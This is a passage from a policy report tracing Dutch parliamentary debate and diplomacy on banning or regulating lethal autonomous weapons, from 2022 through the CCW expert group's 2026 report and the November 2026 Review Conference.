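Valstar asked for a promise that the Netherlands would take no position in the CCW without broad support in NATO. He also asked what had become of a motion that parliament had adopted on 14 December 2021, as the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Initiatiefnota-Belhaj over autonome wapensystemen* records. *Motie van het lid Van Wijngaarden c.s* (Van Wijngaarden, Boswijk and colleagues, 2021) had asked the cabinet to work closely with NATO allies on legal positions and military research concerning autonomous weapons, but did not give allies a veto. Valstar saw little of this cooperation in the ministers' letter. The ministers had written at length about research with NATO, but much less about agreeing on a legal position with allies. Hoekstra referred Valstar to his answer about the overlap between NATO and the UN and did not promise more.

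#### Verification and prior consultation

Valstar was also concerned that the Netherlands would restrict itself while its adversaries did not. He did not want the country to ban weapons out of "supposed moral superiority" and then expect the Americans to defend it with them. He asked the cabinet not to call for a ban until it had consulted parliament again and made clear which weapons the ban might cover. His examples were underwater drones that protect cables and pipelines, and defences against hypersonic missiles.

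Hoekstra did not agree to this. Doing so would have been difficult because the cabinet had already announced its support for a ban in June. Parliament had also rejected a similar request from Van Wijngaarden in December 2021. Ollongren did say that the ban needed the widest possible support, and repeated that it must not cover weapons such as the Patriot.

Valstar received more support on verification. He wanted rules that went beyond clarifying existing law and included checks that potential adversaries would also have to accept. Hoekstra agreed that states would need to make agreements on enforcement, "because otherwise you have nothing".

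Valstar's request for checks on other countries' weapons is hard to reconcile with the letter's modest aim of specifying existing rules. International humanitarian law has no general system for such inspections, so states would have to create one. Inspections would also be technically difficult, because a software change may be enough to remove the human from a decision. Kamp had said it was a very small step from a Harpy drone that needs human permission to attack to one that attacks without it. Valstar, the member most sceptical of a ban, was therefore asking for a more ambitious treaty than the cabinet had proposed. If the cabinet made such checks a condition for joining, a treaty would become much less likely.

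Valstar also asked how far the cabinet differed from the campaign groups and the several dozen countries that had called for a ban. Hoekstra said the cabinet ultimately wanted the same thing as PAX and the Red Cross, but had deliberately chosen a different route.

#### What the ministers promised

Belhaj and Van Dijk had also asked Hoekstra to use a conference on military artificial intelligence, planned for February 2023 in The Hague, to work towards a treaty. He was open to including autonomous weapons but warned that the conference would not come close to solving the problem.

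Rijksoverheid's *Voortgang uitvoering motie Koopmans* (2021) summarises a 2019 motion in which parliament called on the cabinet to press for a treaty or other binding international rules on new potential weapons of mass destruction, a different category from autonomous weapons. The cabinet presented the conference as its way of carrying out that motion, although Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote in January 2023 that they were aiming for a closing declaration and a dialogue about international agreements.

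The chair recorded two promises at the end of the debate, neither of which concerned a treaty. Hoekstra would write to parliament by 15 January 2023 about Dutch plans for the conference. In the same letter, Ollongren would explain whether the cabinet would mention partially autonomous weapons in its "article 100 letters", which the constitution requires before the cabinet sends troops on certain missions abroad. The ministers sent the letter on 26 January and agreed to discuss these weapons whenever they decided to deploy them on such a mission. This gave parliament more insight into how the Netherlands would use autonomous weapons.

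### The motion for a treaty outside the CCW

Van Dijk was not satisfied and asked for a short follow-up debate in the full house, which took place on 22 December 2022. There he and Hammelburg of D66 tabled a motion asking the government to work urgently with like-minded states for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, "if necessary outside the CCW" (Van Dijk and Hammelburg, 2022, *Motie van de leden Jasper van Dijk en Hammelburg*). Most of this was already cabinet policy, but the motion added the urgency and the alternative if the CCW failed.

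Hoekstra advised against the motion. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Autonome wapens*, he said that the cabinet wanted to argue for regulation "in the first instance", and that banning all autonomous weapons was unwise and, for the moment, not feasible. This was an odd objection, because the motion concerned only fully autonomous weapons, which the cabinet had itself promised to help ban. His short answer also put regulation ahead of the ban, which the June letter does not do. He may have been careless, as he had only just seen the text and referred back to the October debate for his reasons.

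The house rejected the motion the same day. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022) lists the parties in favour without a count, but together they held 74 of the 150 seats, two short of a majority. Unlike its coalition partners, D66 voted for the motion, as did the left-wing parties and, on the right, JA21, the farmers' party BBB and Forum for Democracy.

The vote did not change the cabinet's support for a ban, but it left the ministers free to pursue one through the UN alone. In June 2023 Hoekstra and Ollongren told parliament that they were still working for an international ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and for regulation of the others within the UN. They added that the conference in The Hague was not an alternative forum for formal decisions on the subject.

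## How the Netherlands has used the position since 2022

In February 2023, two months after parliament rejected the motion for a treaty outside the CCW, Hammelburg of D66 asked the ministers in writing what they had done to bring about a ban. Hoekstra and Ollongren replied on 11 April, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2023), that Dutch diplomats were pointing out what the various proposals had in common, seeking closer ties with other governments and trying to form broad coalitions. In 2022 the Netherlands had co-signed a 70-country statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament. It had also taken part in a regional conference in Costa Rica.

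The ministers reported no progress on the ban itself. As in 2022, states disagreed on the definitions and on whether a ban was necessary.

Their wording had changed, however. When Hammelburg asked about fully autonomous weapons, the ministers answered that they wanted to ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law and regulate the others. The 2022 letter had also described the ban as one on fully autonomous weapons, but the ministers now described their own aim only in terms of international law. They gave the same answer when Hammelburg asked whether they would speak out more strongly for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

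The legal description is easier to defend in negotiations, since hardly any government will argue for weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and it avoids the dispute about full autonomy. A ban based on it would also require less of other countries, because a government that considers all its own weapons lawful could support the ban without giving anything up, unless states also agree on what makes an autonomous weapon unlawful.

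### The Hague conference on military AI

Hammelburg also asked why the cabinet had not used REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), its conference in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, to get countries to commit to a ban. The ministers had explained the conference's broader purpose beforehand in Rijksoverheid's *Nederlandse inzet REAIM conferentie over verantwoorde AI in het militaire domein* (2023). Armed forces would also use artificial intelligence for data analysis, reconnaissance and decision support, and the cabinet wanted companies and universities to join the discussion because most of the technology comes from the civilian sector.

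REAIM attracted 80 government delegations and 2,000 participants. Nearly 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "Call to Action" on responsible military use of AI. The ministers told Hammelburg that the call was compatible with their efforts for a ban and could contribute to stronger regulation in time. But endorsing it did not commit countries to a ban, which probably made it easier for the military powers to take part.

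The Netherlands has continued this work with South Korea. At a second conference, held in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries signed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". The two governments also sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The cabinet sees these talks as separate from the GGE's and complementary to them.

### The Dutch chairmanship of the GGE

The Netherlands had a more direct role in the GGE, which Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired from 2024 to 2026. In 2023 the CCW's members had instructed the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a protocol, a political declaration or something else. In the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, In den Bosch called this wording a "carefully crafted formula"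 and read out the whole mandate, which also included considering the example of the CCW's existing protocols.

The formula allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same text. It also suited the Dutch position, because in 2022 the ministers had named a protocol only as an example and had not ruled out non-binding alternatives.

During the group's second session in 2024, In den Bosch proposed a "rolling text", a draft he put together from states' proposals and the group's earlier work. He issued revised versions in May and December 2025 and June 2026. The group met formally for ten days a year, and he held informal consultations in between.

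Support grew for turning the draft into a treaty or other instrument. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By 4 September 2026, 76 states had taken this view, 70 of them CCW members, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The 70 were a majority of the CCW's 128 members, but the CCW decides by consensus.

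As chair, In den Bosch could decide how to structure the draft and suggest compromises, but he could hardly campaign for a Dutch proposal. By the same project's count, 26 countries spoke at least five times in the March 2026 session, and the Netherlands was not among them. That month, In den Bosch told Reuters in an interview that progress on a framework to prohibit and restrict these weapons was urgently needed (Le Poidevin (2026)). But he did not decide how far the text would go. When he opened the last session on 31 August, he described the group's task as "nothing less, but also nothing more" than its mandate, and told delegations that they were responsible for delivering it (United Nations (2026)).

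The role did help the Netherlands promote the CCW as the place for these talks. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Working Paper* (2024) says the government regularly briefed countries outside the convention and always included "a pitch" for them to join the talks and the convention. In den Bosch also briefed UN members in New York in October 2025. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* reports that several delegates there recalled the appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC president for states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

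### National policy during the chairmanship

Speaking for itself, the government said much less about a ban. In the 2024 working paper, it praised the GGE as a path towards "a shared understanding" of the weapons and "possible measures and regulations", but did not mention a ban or a protocol.

In den Bosch came somewhat closer to the 2022 position in *UNGA 1C80*, the Kingdom of the Netherlands' national statement to the First Committee in October 2025. He recognised the military necessity of autonomous capabilities and said that "where the current legal framework does not suffice", clear measures that did not depend on a particular technology were needed to protect the international legal order and give industry a framework for responsible innovation. This condition resembles Kamp's argument in 2021 that a treaty would make sense if states found gaps in the law. In 2022, the ministers had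 wanted an explicit ban even if there was no gap.

These were short statements by a country trying to keep the confidence of all sides, so the lack of any mention of a ban is weak evidence of a change in policy. A letter to parliament, in which the cabinet accounts for its own policy, is better evidence. On 15 December 2025, Defence Minister Brekelmans and Foreign Minister Van Weel sent parliament a letter on military AI, which the Tweede Kamer published. They wrote that the Netherlands wanted consensus in the GGE on elements of "a possible future instrument", including a definition, prohibitions, regulations, human judgment and control, and accountability.

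The ministers kept the two tiers and did not withdraw the 2022 position. But they presented the prohibitions as something the group should agree on, and did not repeat that the Netherlands itself wanted a ban. Their one stated priority for the next mandate was to have the states developing or using lethal autonomous weapons on board. They did not ask for negotiations on a protocol.

They also did not mention a request to the AIV and CAVV for the updated advice that the cabinet had promised in 2022. The cabinet had wanted the 2021 advice before a CCW review conference, so the review conference in November 2026 would have been a similar occasion for the update.

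Members of parliament discussed the letter on 28 January 2026, in a committee debate mostly about cyber strategy. According to the Tweede Kamer, Van Lanschot of the CDA encouraged the cabinet to keep leading the international dialogue and said that AI should never fully replace human judgment, especially on matters of life and death. Erkens of the VVD praised the attention to human control but warned against naivety. He said that Russia and Ukraine were both using AI to guide loitering munitions in the last phase of an attack, so that electronic jamming could not stop them. He added that the trend was towards automatic target selection, and asked whether the Netherlands was restricting its own companies while Russia would not hold back.

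Valstar, also of the VVD, had raised much the same worry in 2022, but Erkens could point to a war in which the technology was already in use. D66, which had pressed hardest for a treaty, used its speaking time to discuss cyberattacks and Dutch dependence on foreign technology, such as that of the American company Palantir.

### The report of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September, after talks that continued into the night. In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result" when he presented them the following week to the committee preparing the review conference. The automatic transcript of that meeting is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By his account, the report contains:

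- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems, meant to remain useful as technology changes;
- confirmation that international humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure that users comply with the law, and measures to put it into practice;
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects;
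- measures on responsibility and accountability.

Much of this resembles what the Dutch cabinet had wanted in 2022. France and Spain said the report followed the two-tier approach. The passage on human judgment corresponds to what the ministers had called the main purpose of a ban. The United States, which had often resisted new rules, praised that passage and the characterisation.

Brazil regretted that the final text had dropped the draft's references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and said that it had diluted the prohibitions. Brazil also regretted the omission of the existing ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Including that ban would have helped define the weapons that nobody can use lawfully, which the Dutch aimed to ban. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after a weapon has been modified. The Dutch cabinet had wanted military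 AI to be traceable and had promised to press other countries to review their weapons.

Norway and France also pointed out that the report does not require a person to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Such a rule would be necessary even under the narrow reading of full autonomy, which covers only weapons that rewrite their own criteria.

The ICRC regretted that the group had not settled whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people. This omission fits Dutch policy better, because the Netherlands had not supported such a ban in 2022.

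Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) attributes these demands to American and Russian representatives. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At the preparatory meeting, Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions.

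In den Bosch said that the report did not reflect any single delegation's preferred outcome, so it is not a statement of Dutch policy. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen nevertheless claimed some credit for the Netherlands, writing online that the report was an important step in regulation that the country, as chair, had "helped shape" (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The agreement was not binding (The Hague Insider, *Consensus in Geneva*, 2026).

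The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Nearly everyone at the preparatory meeting wanted to stay in the CCW but disagreed about what to do there. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Ireland said that simply extending the old one was no longer appropriate. France was open to negotiations but would accept another mandate if consensus required it. The United States wanted several more years, with time for legal and technical questions.

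Singapore argued that a binding instrument would hardly be effective unless the states with the most advanced weapons joined. Hoekstra had made the same argument in 2022 against leaving the CCW, but Singapore used it to warn against a premature treaty within the CCW as well. The Dutch preference for the CCW therefore did not settle whether the Netherlands should press for negotiations at that point. In den Bosch promised his support for the next stage both as outgoing chair and "in my national capacity", but did not say which mandate the Netherlands preferred.

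### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a protocol, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft before the end of that year. The Netherlands was not among them, though Van Dijk had suggested Belgium, Brazil and Mexico to Hoekstra as partners in 2022.

On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, under which states would negotiate for fifteen days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later, 163 countries in the First Committee voted for a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The Netherlands did not oppose the resolution. Only the United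 States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained.

Support had been similarly broad in November 2023, when 164 states voted for the first General Assembly resolution on the subject and five voted against it (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The Netherlands later submitted its views to the UN under that resolution. The 2026 resolution asked for "an instrument" without specifying a treaty, so voting for it did not commit a country to binding rules.

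The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In den Bosch attended as the Dutch disarmament ambassador, according to NPO Radio 1's *Worden de 'killer robots' van Palantir in toom gehouden* (2026). His term as chair of the GGE had ended in September, so he no longer had to stay neutral between the proposals.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority then supported Schialer's proposal. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Dutch letter of 2022 does not by itself place the Netherlands in that group, because the ministers had supported a ban without explicitly demanding a legally binding instrument.

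The majority then gave way step by step in closed-door talks, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructed:

| Version | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | Negotiate | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
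| Saturday, around 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text, Saturday morning | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument of undecided legal force |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations. Løvold's sources for the closed meetings are anonymous, but the Associated Press reported the same result. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to its article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

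Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. In the Dutch press, Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026) reported that 128 countries would spend two years working on international rules.

The conference went fairly well by the priority that Brekelmans and Van Weel had set in December 2025, because the major military powers are still taking part. It did much less to advance the explicit ban that the cabinet had promised in 2022 to support. The final mandate no longer refers to prohibitions and restrictions and leaves open whether the instrument will become a binding protocol. Russia or the United States can still block that step at a later CCW meeting. Løvold concluded that countries that want to protect people from these weapons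 must now act outside the CCW, as Belhaj and Van Dijk had urged the Netherlands to do four years earlier.
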